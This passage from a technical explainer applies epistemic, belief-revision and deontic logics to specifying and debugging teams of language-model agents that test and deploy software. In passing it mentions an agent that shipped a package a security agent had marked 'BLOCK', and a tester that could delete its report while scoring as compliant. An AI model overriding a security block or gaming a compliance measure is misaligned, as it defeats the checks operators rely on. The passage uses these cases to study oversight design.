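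Any way of coming to know p satisfies the condition. Moses gives an example with four agents in a line, each holding a number, where Agent 1 must print the largest. If each agent passes along the larger of its own number and the one it has received, Agent 1 needs only one message. If there might be a fifth agent, even knowing all four numbers is not enough. Agent 1 can also learn from silence. If larger numbers always reach it within three time steps, then at time 3 it knows that no larger number is on its way. Similarly, a deployer can learn something from "no push notice for one minute" only if push notices reliably arrive within a minute.

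When actions must happen in a fixed order, the knowledge requirement becomes nested. Suppose a reviewer may approve version 1 only after the tester has passed it, and the deployer may ship it only after the reviewer has approved it. Let t be "version 1 has passed its tests". Moses proves that, if the agents remember what they have done, the deployer must know that the reviewer knows that the tester knows t. Chandy and Misra showed earlier that, when messages have no time limits, agents can gain this knowledge only through a chain of messages from tester to reviewer to deployer. If the log contains no such chain, the deployer acted without that knowledge. The theorem applies to facts that, like t, stay true once they become true. A push can make p false at any time, so the deployer does not know p even after a complete chain of approvals.

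### Agents that act at random or malfunction

The proof assumed that the deployer's local state determines whether it ships. But language models usually sample their outputs, so the deployer may ship one time and wait another in the same local state. This makes little difference to a guarantee that allows no exceptions. If the deployer sometimes ships in a local state where p can be false, it can ship while p is false, provided the sampling does not depend on p.

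But most real requirements allow a small rate of failure. In *Probably Approximately Knowing*, Zamir and Moses (2020) study rules of the form "when the agent acts, φ should be true with probability at least 1 − ε²". They prove that the agent's average degree of belief in φ when it acts equals the probability that φ is true when it acts. Degree of belief here means the probability of φ given the agent's local state, which may differ from the confidence a language model expresses.

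Suppose 99% of the versions a deployer ships must work, so ε is 0.1. The deployer's degree of doubt when it ships a version must then average at most 0.01. Its doubt can exceed 0.1 in at most a tenth of releases, or the average would be higher. So in at least 90% of releases, the deployer's local state must make it at least 90% probable that the version works. The other releases may be riskier, so one release on weak evidence does not prove that the system breaks the rule.

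*A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2024) deals with agents whose record of their own actions and observations may be wrong without their noticing. In it, van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and colleagues explain that if such faults are merely possible, no agent can ever know that it is working correctly, even when it is. A language model that can "remember" a test result it never received is a similar case. For such agents, a rule requiring K p would stop every release. The paper uses a weaker condition, K(c → p), where c is "this agent is working correctly". The deployer meets this condition if its inputs, correctly recorded, would establish p. Someone else then has to check c, for example by comparing the deployer's record with the server's logs.

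### Common knowledge and the coordinated attack

Some joint actions require common knowledge. E φ means that everyone in the group knows φ, and E E φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ. φ is common knowledge, written C φ, when such statements are true for any number of Es. On a diagram of the points, C φ is true at a point when φ is true at every point reachable from it in any number of steps, where each step links two points that some member of the group cannot tell apart. In the deployment example, such steps connect all three worlds and p is false in at least one of them, so p is not common knowledge in w1. "If there was no push, the current version passes" is common knowledge because it is true in all three.

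Every agent can know a fact without it being common knowledge. Halpern and Moses compare a father who tells his children together that at least one of them has a muddy forehead with a father who tells each child privately. Every child knows the fact in both cases, but only the group announcement makes it common knowledge. The same difference can arise between sending direct messages to several agents and posting in a channel that all of them are known to read.

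The classic example of an action that needs common knowledge is the coordinated attack, which Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals camped on opposite hills win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have not agreed on a plan, they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack unless certain that the other will too. A software counterpart is a client and a server that must switch to a new data format at the same moment, because either one breaks if it switches alone.

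Halpern and Moses show that no fixed plan for exchanging messages lets the generals attack:

1. If no message arrives, neither general attacks, since they have no prior plan.
2. Suppose that k delivered messages are never enough for an attack, but that some plan leads to one after k + 1.
3. The general who sent the last message cannot tell whether it arrived. If that general attacks when the message arrives, the same general attacks when it does not.
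4. The plan never lets one general attack alone, so the other must also attack without the last message.
5. Both then attack after only k delivered messages, which contradicts step 2. So no number of messages is enough.

Acknowledgements do not help, because each delivery adds only one level of knowledge. When General A's message arrives, B knows that A wants to attack, but A does not know that B knows. When B's reply arrives, A knows that B knows, but B does not know whether the reply arrived.

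Generals who must attack together need common knowledge that they are attacking. Suppose both are attacking. At every point that A cannot distinguish from this one, A has the same information and so attacks, and B attacks too because a correct plan never has one general attack alone. A therefore knows that both are attacking, and by the same reasoning so does B. So whenever both attack, everyone knows it (E). The same argument applies at each point the generals consider possible, so everyone also knows that everyone knows it (E E), and so on for every further level, which is common knowledge.

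Halpern and Moses prove that unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge. Their theorem covers systems where it is always possible that no more messages will arrive, and where an agent that receives no messages cannot rule out that its own were lost. In such a system, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have become common knowledge without any messages. For example, agents with a shared clock can have common knowledge that it is five o'clock, but not that one of them has proposed switching formats at five.

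For AI agents on a channel that can lose messages, this rules out any guarantee that two of them will make a newly agreed change at the same moment, or even that if one makes the change, the other eventually will. More capable models would not help, because the proof depends only on what information reaches each agent.

Even messages that always arrive still cannot create common knowledge if they may take arbitrarily long. Fagin and colleagues show that even a small uncertainty about delivery time prevents it. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message that arrives within one second, but they have no shared clock and the message does not include its sending time. Alice must wait one second to know that Bob knows she sent it. Every further level of "Alice knows that Bob knows" takes another second, so they never reach common knowledge. If they share a clock and the message includes its sending time,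 they have common knowledge one second after that time.

### Conditions that weaker channels can meet

Few tasks require agents to act at exactly the same time. Halpern and Moses define weaker forms of common knowledge that each support a looser form of coordination. In every row of the table, the agents also know that the others will come to know the fact in the same way, and so on.

| Condition | When agents come to know the fact | Sufficient communication | Coordination it supports |
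|---|---|---|---|
| ε-common knowledge | within ε time units of one another | a broadcast that reaches everyone within ε time units of one another | all act within ε of one another |
| Eventual common knowledge | each at some time | a broadcast that reaches everyone eventually | all act sooner or later |
| Timestamped common knowledge | at time T on their own clocks | a limit on delivery time and on the difference between clocks | each acts at T on its own clock |

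None of these conditions helps the generals, because their messages may never arrive, but they can still succeed with high probability. Suppose each message has an independent 10% chance of getting lost. If A sends five copies and attacks, and B attacks on receiving any of them, the chance that A attacks alone is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. For the client and server, the simplest solution may be to have the server accept both formats for a week, so that they don't have to switch at the same time.

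A shared record can also help. Halpern and Moses observe that if all agents' knowledge is based on one common memory, whatever one agent knows is common knowledge. Language-model agents that read a shared release page do not automatically meet this condition, because each may act on an older copy in its context.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists such stale reads among the errors that arise between agents. It also cites an experiment that injected faults into agents' messages over 29,000 executions. Flat teams, which had an alternative path for the evidence, kept 53% of their task success, while teams organised as a sequence or a hierarchy kept about 3%. The paper reports that 21% of the failures produced no immediate signal. Alternative paths evidently make a single lost message much less harmful, although they cannot give agents common knowledge.

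### Logical omniscience

So far, an agent has known everything that follows from its local state. Real agents do not draw every conclusion. Suppose the deployer's context contains two lines, one saying that the tests on version 1 ended at 14:02 and another saying that version 2 became current at 14:05. Together they imply that there was a push after the test, so K q is true. The deployer nevertheless reports that nothing has changed and ships. The problem of logical omniscience is a conflict between four statements:

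1. An agent knows φ exactly when φ is true in every world it considers possible.
2. The laws of logic hold in every world it considers possible.
3. Therefore an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, including all logical truths.
4. Real agents do not know everything that follows from what they know.

The first two statements imply the third, and the fourth contradicts it. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare several ways out.

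Awareness logic changes statement 1 so that an agent knows φ only if φ is true in every world it considers possible and the agent is also aware of φ. The model lists the formulas that each agent is aware of in each world. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) gives awareness, implicit knowledge and explicit knowledge separate operators, which makes it possible to record an inference that an agent missed. If K stands for implicit and X for explicit knowledge, the deployer's failure is K q ∧ ¬X q. However, somebody has to supply the list of formulas. An analyst who leaves q off the deployer's list because the deployer ignored the push has redescribed the failure without explaining it.

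Algorithmic knowledge replaces statement 1 altogether. The agent knows φ if a particular algorithm, given φ, returns "yes"; it may also return "no" or "don't know". For a language model, the algorithm could be a fixed prompt such as "Has anyone pushed since the last test?" This is easy to run, but a model may answer "yes" without any support in its context. The question may also prompt an inference the model had not made when it shipped, so a correct answer does not show that it knew q at the time.

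Another reply rejects statement 2 and allows impossible worlds, where the laws of logic or arithmetic can fail. An agent that believes 17 times 24 is 418 considers possible only worlds where it is. A modeller can therefore express as formulas the wrong calculations that ordinary Kripke models cannot represent. Halpern and Pucella recommend impossible worlds when an agent has an imperfect grasp of the situation, awareness logic when it lacks a concept, and algorithmic knowledge when the modeller can say how the agent computes its answers. They also find that impossible worlds can represent mistakes about probability that awareness logic cannot, such as giving two equivalent statements different probabilities.

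Halpern and Pucella prove that in the most general forms of all these approaches, no special principle about knowledge remains valid, not even the principle that an agent that knows "φ and ψ" knows φ. An analyst must then list or compute each piece of knowledge separately, and can derive very little from a specification.

The remaining reply is to keep all of the logic and read K as "the agent has the information that φ". Statement 4 is then about something different, what an agent has worked out, so the conflict disappears. This reading suits the knowledge of preconditions principle, whose proof depends only on local states and not on what the agent infers. If K p is false, even a perfect reasoner in the deployer's place could not have been sure that the version worked. But K p can be true even if the deployer failed to notice that it worked.

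Moses therefore divides system design into two tasks, getting the necessary information to the agent and making sure the agent detects that it has that information. The language model does not have to do the second task itself. A release script can compare the version number in the test report with the current version number and ship only if they match. The script must also block pushes between the comparison and the release, or the deployer will again ship a version that nobody has tested.

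## Specifying beliefs and how messages change them

A release script that requires K p, where p is "the current version passes its tests", would stop the deployer from shipping a good version by luck. Explaining why the deployer tried to ship requires knowing what it believed, so a specification also needs the belief operator B and rules for how messages change beliefs.

The standard logic of belief, KD45, requires beliefs to be consistent but allows them to be false, so it can model a deployer that wrongly assumes nobody has pushed. That deployer considers only w1 possible, so it still believes p in w2, where version 2 is broken and p is false. Its accessibility relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean, as KD45 requires, because it links every world, including w1, only to w1.

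In KD45, agents also believe that their own beliefs are true. The accessibility relation is Euclidean, so any world v that is accessible from a world u is also accessible from itself (take v as both of the worlds in the condition). B φ → φ is therefore true in every world the agent considers possible. In this logic, asking the deployer to think again without new information can't expose its mistake.

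### Public announcements

Dynamic epistemic logic adds operators for events that change what agents know or believe. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Plaza published the first such logic in 1989. It covers public announcements, which all agents receive together. Announcing φ deletes every world where φ is false and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The formula [φ!]ψ means that ψ is true after a truthful announcement of φ. If φ is false, the formula counts as true, since nobody could truthfully announce φ.

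Suppose the builder posts "no push since the test" where every agent reads it. In symbols, the post announces ¬q, where q is "the builder has pushed version 2". An analyst can work out whether the deployer will then know p without drawing the new model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) gives rules for rewriting a formula with announcements as one without them:

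1. [¬q!]K p is equivalent to ¬q → K[¬q!]p. The deployer will know p after a truthful announcement if it already knows that p would be true after one.
2. [¬q!]p is equivalent to ¬q → p, because an announcement does not change the facts.
3. Together these give ¬q → K(¬q → p).

The deployer already knows ¬q → p from "tests passed", so the builder's message would be enough. The analyst can establish this before the builder sends it.

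The post also makes p common knowledge. This follows because the definition assumes that the message is true, that everyone receives and accepts it, and that everyone knows this about everyone else. A channel that can lose messages does not meet these assumptions, as the coordinated attack shows, so an analyst who models it with public announcements will credit the agents with knowledge they don't have.

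### True messages that become false

Suppose a coordinator tells the deployer, "The current version passes, and you do not know it." In symbols this is p ∧ ¬K p, which is true in w1 and w3. Announcing it deletes w2. The deployer then knows p, because p is true in both remaining worlds, so the coordinator's sentence is now false.

Logicians call this a Moore sentence, after G. E. Moore's puzzle about saying "p is true but I do not believe p". Holliday and Icard (2010), in *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic*, call such sentences self-refuting, because learning them always makes them false. Nobody can know such a sentence about themselves either. To know "p, and you do not know p", the deployer would have to both know p and not know it.

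An auditor reading a log should therefore compare the coordinator's message with the state just before delivery, since comparing it with the state after delivery would make the coordinator look dishonest. A requirement that recipients know the content of every message would also be impossible to meet.

Messages that report ignorance need checking because announcing them can make them false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem of van Ditmarsch and Kooi that a true message stays true when announced if it is built with "and" and "or" from facts, negated facts and statements that someone knows something. For a single agent that is right about its own beliefs, Holliday and Icard prove that every message that can become false when announced is a Moore sentence, even if it doesn't look like one. With several agents, other kinds of messages can also become false.

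### Events that only some agents see

Agents also send direct messages and act unobserved. Baltag, Moss and Solecki introduced event models in 1998 to represent this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their main idea as modelling events the same way as situations. The analyst lists the events that might have happened and which of them each agent cannot tell apart. Each event has a precondition, which must hold for the event to happen. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) also gives events postconditions, which specify how they change the facts. A push needs postconditions because it can make p false.

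After everyone has read the tester's report on version 1, there is one world, in which q is false and p is true. The builder may now push without the others seeing it, and the deployer knows this. The tester wrongly thinks that the repository locks itself after a test run and that everyone knows it does. The event model needs four events, each with a precondition that is always true.

| Event | Effect on the facts | Builder considers possible | Deployer considers possible | Tester considers possible |
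|---|---|---|---|---|
| e0: no push, and everyone is certain of it | none | e0 | e0 | e0 |
| e1: no push | none | e1 | e1, e2, e3 | e0 |
| e2: push of a broken version | q true, p false | e2, e3 | e1, e2, e3 | e0 |
| e3: push of a sound version | q true, p true | e2, e3 | e1, e2, e3 | e0 |

The product update combines this table with the starting model:

1. Pair each world with every event whose precondition is true there. One world and four events give four new worlds, w0 to w3, numbered after their events.
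2. Set the facts according to the postconditions. World w0 has the same facts as w1.
3. Give an agent access from one pair to another if it had access both between the old worlds and between the events.

For the builder and the deployer, w1, w2 and w3 form the same model as in the original deployment example, but here the analyst has derived it from a description of events instead of drawing it by hand. *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) uses a similar pattern for a letter that Anne may or may not have read.

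Now suppose nobody pushes, so the system is in w1. Does the tester believe that the deployer knows the current version is the tested one? The current version is the tested one exactly when nobody has pushed, so the formula is B_tester K_deployer ¬q.

1. From w1, the tester considers only w0 possible.
2. From w0, the deployer considers only w0 possible, and ¬q is true there. So K_deployer ¬q is true at w0, and B_tester K_deployer ¬q is true at w1.
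3. From w1, the deployer also considers w2 and w3 possible, where q is true. So K_deployer ¬q is false at w1.

The tester correctly believes that nobody has pushed but is wrong about what the deployer knows. Reading the repository would not correct the mistake, because the repository looks the same in w0 and w1. The tester also sees no reason to tell the deployer that version 1 is still current, although that message would have helped.

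An analyst needs only one event model for each type of message, because the same event model can be used with any starting model. But the product update assumes that agents never forget, so an agent that can tell two worlds apart can still tell their successors apart after any event. This assumption fails for a language-model agent whose software has cut a push notice from its context window. The analyst has to recompute that agent's accessibility relation from the context window after each cut.

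### Trust

So far, every recipient has accepted what it was told. Liau's logic, which appeared in *Belief, information acquisition, and trust in multi-agent systems* (2003), makes acceptance depend on trust. It has three operators. B_i φ means that agent i believes φ, I_ij φ that i has received the information φ from j, and T_ij φ that i trusts j's judgement on φ. Dastani, Herzig and colleagues (2005), in *Inferring Trust*, give its central axiom as

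(B_i I_ij φ ∧ T_ij φ) → B_i φ.

If the deployer believes that the tester has reported φ, and trusts the tester on φ, then it believes φ.

In the deployment example, the tester reported t, "version 1 has passed its tests". Under the axiom, the deployer believes t because it trusts the tester. To get from t to p, the deployer must also believe ¬q, which nobody reported. So when it ships a broken version in w2, the error comes from its own assumption of ¬q. The tester is not at fault, and making the deployer trust it less would be the wrong repair.

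The axiom also implies that if an agent believes it received a report but does not believe the report, it does not trust the sender on that point. If the release engineer that shipped a package marked "BLOCK" had registered the warning, then either it did not trust the security agent's judgement or it believed the warning and shipped the package anyway.

In Liau's logic, an agent trusts a source on one proposition at a time, and trusting it on φ does not imply trusting it on everything that follows from φ. Further principles are optional, and some are risky. Under symmetric trust, an agent that trusts a source on φ also trusts it on ¬φ. This principle would be wrong for a tester under pressure to release, whose reports of failure deserve more trust than its reports of success. Under transferability, an agent trusts any source it believes a colleague trusts, so one careless agent's trust can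 spread through the team.

The logic describes the consequences of trust but not where trust comes from, as Dastani and colleagues point out. They add topics and questions to the logic. In their example, an agent that needs an interest rate first asks a web service for an exchange rate that the agent already knows. If the answer is right, the agent trusts the service on all financial information. They assume that the service is not trying to seem trustworthy. Even if that is true, a service can be right about a well-known rate and wrong about an obscure one. Other methods represent trust as a number learned from an agent's record.

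### Reports that contradict a belief

Suppose the tester says p, the builder says ¬p, and the deployer registers both messages. If the deployer trusted both senders on these claims, it would believe both p and ¬p, which principle D rules out. So it cannot trust both, but the logic does not determine which to distrust.

A single correction causes a similar problem. Suppose the deployer considers only w1 possible, and the builder truthfully announces q. The announcement deletes w1, where q is false, and leaves the deployer with no accessible worlds, so the deployer then believes everything, including p and ¬p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that deleting worlds always preserves transitivity and the Euclidean condition, but not seriality, so an announcement can turn a KD45 model into one that is not KD45. Allowing only announcements that every agent already considers possible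 would prevent this, but it would also rule out the corrections a debugger most needs to study.

Deleting worlds cannot model a correction, which has to restore a possibility that the agent had dismissed. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to rank worlds by plausibility. An agent believes whatever is true in all its most plausible worlds, and the less plausible ones remain in the model. Suppose the deployer ranks w1 first, w3 second and w2 last. The deployer believes p but does not know p. When the builder reports a push, w2 and w3 move above w1 and keep their order, so the ranking becomes w3, w2, w1. The deployer now believes q. If the builder then says that the report was a mistake, w1 moves back to the top.

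Belardinelli and Zhang identify two limits of this approach. First, agents in these models are always right about what their own beliefs are, so the models cannot represent a language model that says it has made no assumption about pushes while acting as if there had been none. Second, plausibility models cannot handle some hedged messages. Suppose the builder says "there might have been a push", and the deployer should stop believing that there was none without coming to believe that there was one. This would require w1 to tie with w2 or w3 in plausibility. But the update first compares the plausibility of events and uses the old ranking only when events are equally plausible, so worlds that differed in rank before the message never tie after it.

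Their alternative works on ordinary Kripke models. If an agent believes φ and hears that φ might be false, the update adds worlds where φ is false to those the agent considers possible. For the deployer, the update adds w2 and w3, after which the deployer believes neither ¬q nor p. The update has some of the standard properties of giving up a belief but lacks others, and sometimes the agent still believes φ afterwards.

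### Standards for revising beliefs

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) proposed the AGM postulates, general standards for how a single agent should revise its beliefs. Success requires the agent to believe the new information. Consistency requires its beliefs not to contradict one another, unless the new information contradicts itself. If the agent did not believe the opposite of the new information, Vacuity requires it to keep its old beliefs and add the new one, along with whatever follows from them together. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) extends these standards to a Kripke model of several agents, one of which learns a fact.

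The first method tested is full-meet revision, which adds the new belief if it is compatible with the old ones, and otherwise resets every agent to believing only logical truths before adding it. This method satisfies all the generalised AGM postulates. Yet if the builder uses it to correct the deployer, the tester loses its belief that version 1 passed. Satisfying the postulates therefore does not guarantee a sensible revision.

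Their second method uses event models. When new information is compatible with the agent's beliefs, the method deletes the worlds that conflict with it. Otherwise, it changes the facts in each world the agent considers possible just enough to make the information true. Other agents notice nothing and keep their beliefs. The table shows how the methods handle a deployer that believes ¬q and p when the builder tells it q.

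| Method | Worlds that then determine its beliefs | Belief about p |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting worlds | none | both p and ¬p |
| Plausibility, with w3 ranked above w2 | w3 | p |
| Plausibility, with w2 and w3 equal | w2 and w3 | neither |
| Full-meet revision | all worlds where q is true | neither |
| Event-based revision | w1 with q changed to true | p |

With event-based revision, the deployer accepts that a push has occurred but still believes that the current version passes. It had believed p only because version 1 had passed and was still current. The model does not record reasons for beliefs, so the deployer keeps believing p after that reason no longer holds. Ranking w3 above w2 has the same effect. A release rule that requires only B p would let this deployer ship an untested version.

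Thielscher and Son also extend Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for a series of revisions. One of these, DP2, requires that if a second message contradicts the first, the result must be the same as if only the second had arrived. Suppose the deployer considers only w1 and w2 possible, so it expects any new version to be broken. The builder says "I pushed" and then "that was a mistake, I did not". Event-based revision first deletes w1 and then changes q to false in w2. This leaves a world with no push and a failing version, so the deployer believes that version 1 is broken. If only the second message had arrived, the deployer would believe that version 1 passes. Thielscher and Son prove that event-based revision satisfies DP2 only under certain conditions. Full-meet revision also fails DP2.

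Their third method always changes the facts and never deletes worlds. In the same example, the deployer ends up undecided about p whether it receives both messages or only the second, as DP2 requires. Thielscher and Son state that this method satisfies all their postulates, but the example appears to contradict that. The deployer did not believe q at the start, so Vacuity requires that it still believe p after the message "no push", as it would if w2 were deleted. The theorem seems to need a further restriction.

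The postulates concern only beliefs about facts, so they do not specify what the tester should believe about the deployer after a correction. In both event-based methods, the tester does not notice the correction, so if it believed that the deployer believed ¬q, it continues to believe that. A private message that corrects one agent's belief can therefore leave another agent with a false nested belief.

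### Choices in writing the specification

The first choice is between knowledge (K) and belief (B). Conditions that protect users, such as the release rule, should use K, because an agent can believe p for bad reasons or keep believing it after the reasons no longer hold. B is better for explaining what an agent did, although its accessibility relation is harder to establish. In some theory-of-mind experiments, that relation is learned from behaviour.

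How deeply to nest the operators depends on the decision. Whether the deployer may ship depends on K_deployer p, which has one level. Whether the tester warns the deployer depends on B_tester K_deployer ¬q, which has two. Extra levels require more computation. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025) note in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* that these models grow without limit as actions accumulate, even though there are only finitely many combinations of facts. This is possible because worlds with the same facts can differ in what the agents believe, as w0 and w1 do. A private message needs at least two events, one for what happened and one for what the others think happened, so it can double the number of worlds, and ten such messages could turn one world into 1,024.

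Public channels keep the model small, because an announcement never adds a world, and they are also easier to check. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking formulas with public announcements on an ordinary Kripke model takes polynomial time. With general event models the problem is PSPACE-complete, which suggests that the worst cases take exponential time. Some researchers also use model checkers of this kind to guide language models.

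A public channel reveals every message to every agent, which is unacceptable when an agent has to protect a client's secrets. A semi-private message is a compromise in which the other agents see that the deployer has received the test result, but not what the result is. They then know that the deployer knows whether the version passed.

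## Specifying what agents must and may do

A deployer that knows the current version passes its tests may still lack permission to ship it, so a specification also has to state what each agent must and may do. Standard deontic logic treats O (obligation) and P (permission) as box and diamond over the acceptable worlds, and writes a prohibition as an obligation not to do something, O ¬φ. Its principle K is O(φ → ψ) → (O φ → O ψ), and its principle D is O φ → ¬O ¬φ. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) also lists necessitation, which makes O φ true whenever φ is a law of logic.

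### When no world is acceptable

Suppose a coordinator orders the deployer to deploy today (O d) and a security agent orders it not to (O ¬d). No world satisfies both orders, so no world is acceptable. Let x be any statement at all, such as "the deployer deletes the repository". Without D, the duty to make x true follows in three steps:

1. d → (¬d → x) is a law of logic, so by necessitation O(d → (¬d → x)).
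2. From this and O d, K gives O(¬d → x).
3. From this and O ¬d, K gives O x.

A planning agent that derived its duties from this rulebook would conclude that it must delete the repository. A consistency check with D can detect such a conflict before any agent runs, but it has to cover every situation the agents can reach, because two rules may conflict only when both apply.

Some conflicts are unavoidable, and an agent still needs to reason about its other duties. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) starts from a weaker system by Brian Chellas in which O d and O ¬d can both be true without making everything obligatory. K does not hold in Chellas's system, so step 3 fails. The drawback is that separate duties no longer combine, so a duty to run the tests and a duty to file a report do not imply a duty to do both.

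### Ross's paradox

In standard deontic logic, a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it, a result known as Ross's paradox. In the deployment example, let m be "the tester sends its report" and b be "the tester deletes the report", and suppose the tester has a duty to send the report (O m). Since m → (m ∨ b) is a law of logic, O(m ∨ b) follows from O m by necessitation and K.

This is not a contradiction, and a tester that deletes the report still violates O m. But it also fulfils O(m ∨ b), so a compliance score that counted derived duties would credit the deletion. A monitor should therefore check the rules people wrote, not the duties derived from them.

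Engesser and Ciabattoni block the inference by allowing obligations only for single propositions, not for combinations such as m ∨ b. But some real duties offer a choice. Article 20 of the European Union's AI law, quoted in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025), requires a provider whose high-risk system breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under the restriction, an analyst has to write "takes corrective action" as a single proposition and define elsewhere what counts. In standard deontic logic, the analyst can write the choice directly but should add that each option is permissible, because O(m ∨ b) does not imply P b.

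### Chisholm's puzzle

Rules often specify what to do after someone has broken another rule. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic cannot handle such "contrary-to-duty" obligations. Suppose there is a release freeze, and let a be "the deployer announces a release". The rules and the facts are:

1. O ¬d: the deployer ought not to deploy.
2. O(¬d → ¬a): it ought to be that if the deployer does not deploy, it does not announce.
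3. d → O a: if it deploys, it ought to announce, so that engineers can watch for faults.
4. d: it deploys.

These sentences seem consistent, but they lead to a contradiction.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | O(¬d → ¬a) → (O ¬d → O ¬a) | principle K |
| 6 | O ¬d → O ¬a | lines 2 and 5 |
| 7 | O ¬a | lines 1 and 6 |
| 8 | O a | lines 3 and 4 |
| 9 | O a → ¬O ¬a | principle D |
| 10 | ¬O ¬a | lines 8 and 9; contradicts line 7 |

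The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* concludes that something must be wrong with the formulas, the logic or our intuitions. The deployer does not deploy in any acceptable world, so rule 3 covers what to do in an unacceptable one. Standard deontic logic only separates acceptable worlds from the rest, so it cannot rank breaking the freeze with an announcement above breaking it without one.

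Rewriting the rules does not help much. If rule 3 becomes O(d → a), the contradiction disappears, but the new formula follows from rule 1, because d → a is true wherever d is false. O(d → ¬a) follows in the same way, so the new rule gives the deployer no more reason to announce than not to. If rule 2 becomes ¬d → O ¬a, it follows from the fact that the deployer deployed, so it too adds nothing to the other statements.

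Sometimes the contradiction comes from how a rule is worded. Lawniczak puts Article 20 into Chisholm's form with a rule that a provider whose system complies "must not" take corrective action, but acknowledges that "need not" may be the better reading. Similarly, if the deployer merely need not announce when it does not deploy, line 7 no longer follows and the contradiction disappears. An analyst should check the wording before adopting a more complicated logic.

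### Repairs and what they give up

The contradiction depends on two kinds of inference. Factual detachment derives a duty from what happened (line 8), and deontic detachment derives one from what ought to have happened (line 7). Each repair restricts one of these inferences or suspends a rule.

Dyadic deontic logic expresses conditional obligation with a two-place operator, O(ψ/φ), which means "ψ is obligatory given φ". *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) gives the standard definition, under which the formula is true when ψ holds in all the best worlds where φ holds. This definition requires a ranking of worlds.

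| Rank | Does the deployer deploy? | Does it announce? |
|---|---|---|
| best | no | no |
| second | yes | yes |
| worst | yes | no |
| worst | no | yes |

The best world overall has no deployment, the best world without a deployment has no announcement, and the best world with a deployment has an announcement, so all three rules are true together. The ban on deploying remains true after the deployer breaks it, so the deployment still counts as a violation.

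The drawback is that factual detachment fails. O(a/d) and d do not imply the plain obligation O a, and O ¬a is true because nobody announces anything in the best world overall. An agent using this logic must determine what is obligatory given everything that has happened so far.

Conditional obligation also makes it hard to apply a general rule to a particular case. A ban on deploying should apply on Tuesdays even if it doesn't mention them, but the general ban O ¬d does not imply the conditional ban O(¬d/φ) for every condition φ. If it did, the ban could have no exceptions. Parent discusses an example by John Horty in which etiquette forbids eating with your fingers but requires it for asparagus.

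Suppose the freeze has a similar exception, that the deployer ought to deploy if a customer has asked for a release (c). Nobody deploys in the best worlds, but the deployer does deploy in the best of the worlds where a customer has asked. So no best world contains a customer request, and O ¬c is true, meaning that customers ought not to ask for a release.

Parent's solution depends on when one rule overrides another. There are three conditions:

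1. The two rules require incompatible things.
2. The overriding rule applies in a more specific situation.
3. An agent in that situation could still obey the general rule.

The customer exception meets all three conditions, so a deployer that ships on request has violated nothing. The rule "if you deploy, deploy to 1% of users first" fails the last condition, because a deployer to which it applies has already broken the freeze, and a careful rollout doesn't undo that. A debugger needs this distinction to tell a legitimate exception from a violation followed by an attempt to limit the harm.

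If worlds where the deployer deploys on request count as no worse than worlds where nobody deploys, the absurd ban on requests disappears. But so does the general ban on deploying, because some of the best worlds now contain a deployment. Parent calls this the drowning effect and notes that it makes compliance checks harder, since they need the rule to be in force. The proposed remedy is to rank worlds by how normal they are as well as by how good they are.

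**Defeasible rules.** Gupta and colleagues use answer set programming, in which a program is a set of rules and its solutions are sets of facts that fit those rules. They write an obligation as a constraint that eliminates every solution that violates it, unless other rules in the program prove that the violation occurred. If the program contains the fact d, the ban on deploying no longer applies, and the only remaining solution contains an announcement.

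This is simple to run, but the ban stops applying exactly when the deployer breaks it. One version of their program sets a flag when it ignores an obligation, and a debugger could use the flag as a record. However, they encode the asparagus exception the same way as Chisholm's violation, so the flag would not show which had occurred.

In **input/output logic**, a rule pairs a condition with a result and is neither true nor false. A procedure applies the rules to the facts to compute what is obligatory. According to *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025), two standard versions of the procedure produce a contradiction in Chisholm's case. A constrained version, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre published in 2001, uses only the largest sets of rules whose results are consistent with a chosen constraint. If the constraint is that the deployer deployed, this version leaves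 out the ban and returns a duty to announce.

As *A geometrical view of I/O logic* (2019) points out, this removes the primary obligation, and an apparent violation could also be an exception, which calls for the opposite treatment. Constrained input/output logic also has no known proof theory, so an analyst cannot justify its verdict with a line-by-line derivation like the one above. Conditional obligation keeps the broken rule in force, which is an advantage when investigating a breach.

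### Whose obligation failed

"It ought to be that no untested version reaches users" does not specify which agent must prevent it. A debugger needs to know, because the repair has to change a particular agent. Duties can also pass from one agent to another. Lawniczak explains that, under Article 36 of the AI Act, a separate public authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation of an organisation that assesses AI systems when that organisation stops meeting its requirements.

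STIT ("seeing to it that") logic adds an operator for what an agent brings about. The formula [i]φ means that agent i's action guarantees φ, whatever the other agents do. Suppose the builder and the deployer act at the same moment, and an untested version reaches users (u) only if the builder pushes it and the deployer ships it.

| Builder | Deployer | u | Does the builder see to it that ¬u? | Does the deployer see to it that ¬u? |
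|---|---|---|---|---|
| waits | waits | false | yes | yes |
| waits | ships | false | yes | no |
| pushes | waits | false | no | yes |
| pushes | ships | true | no | no |

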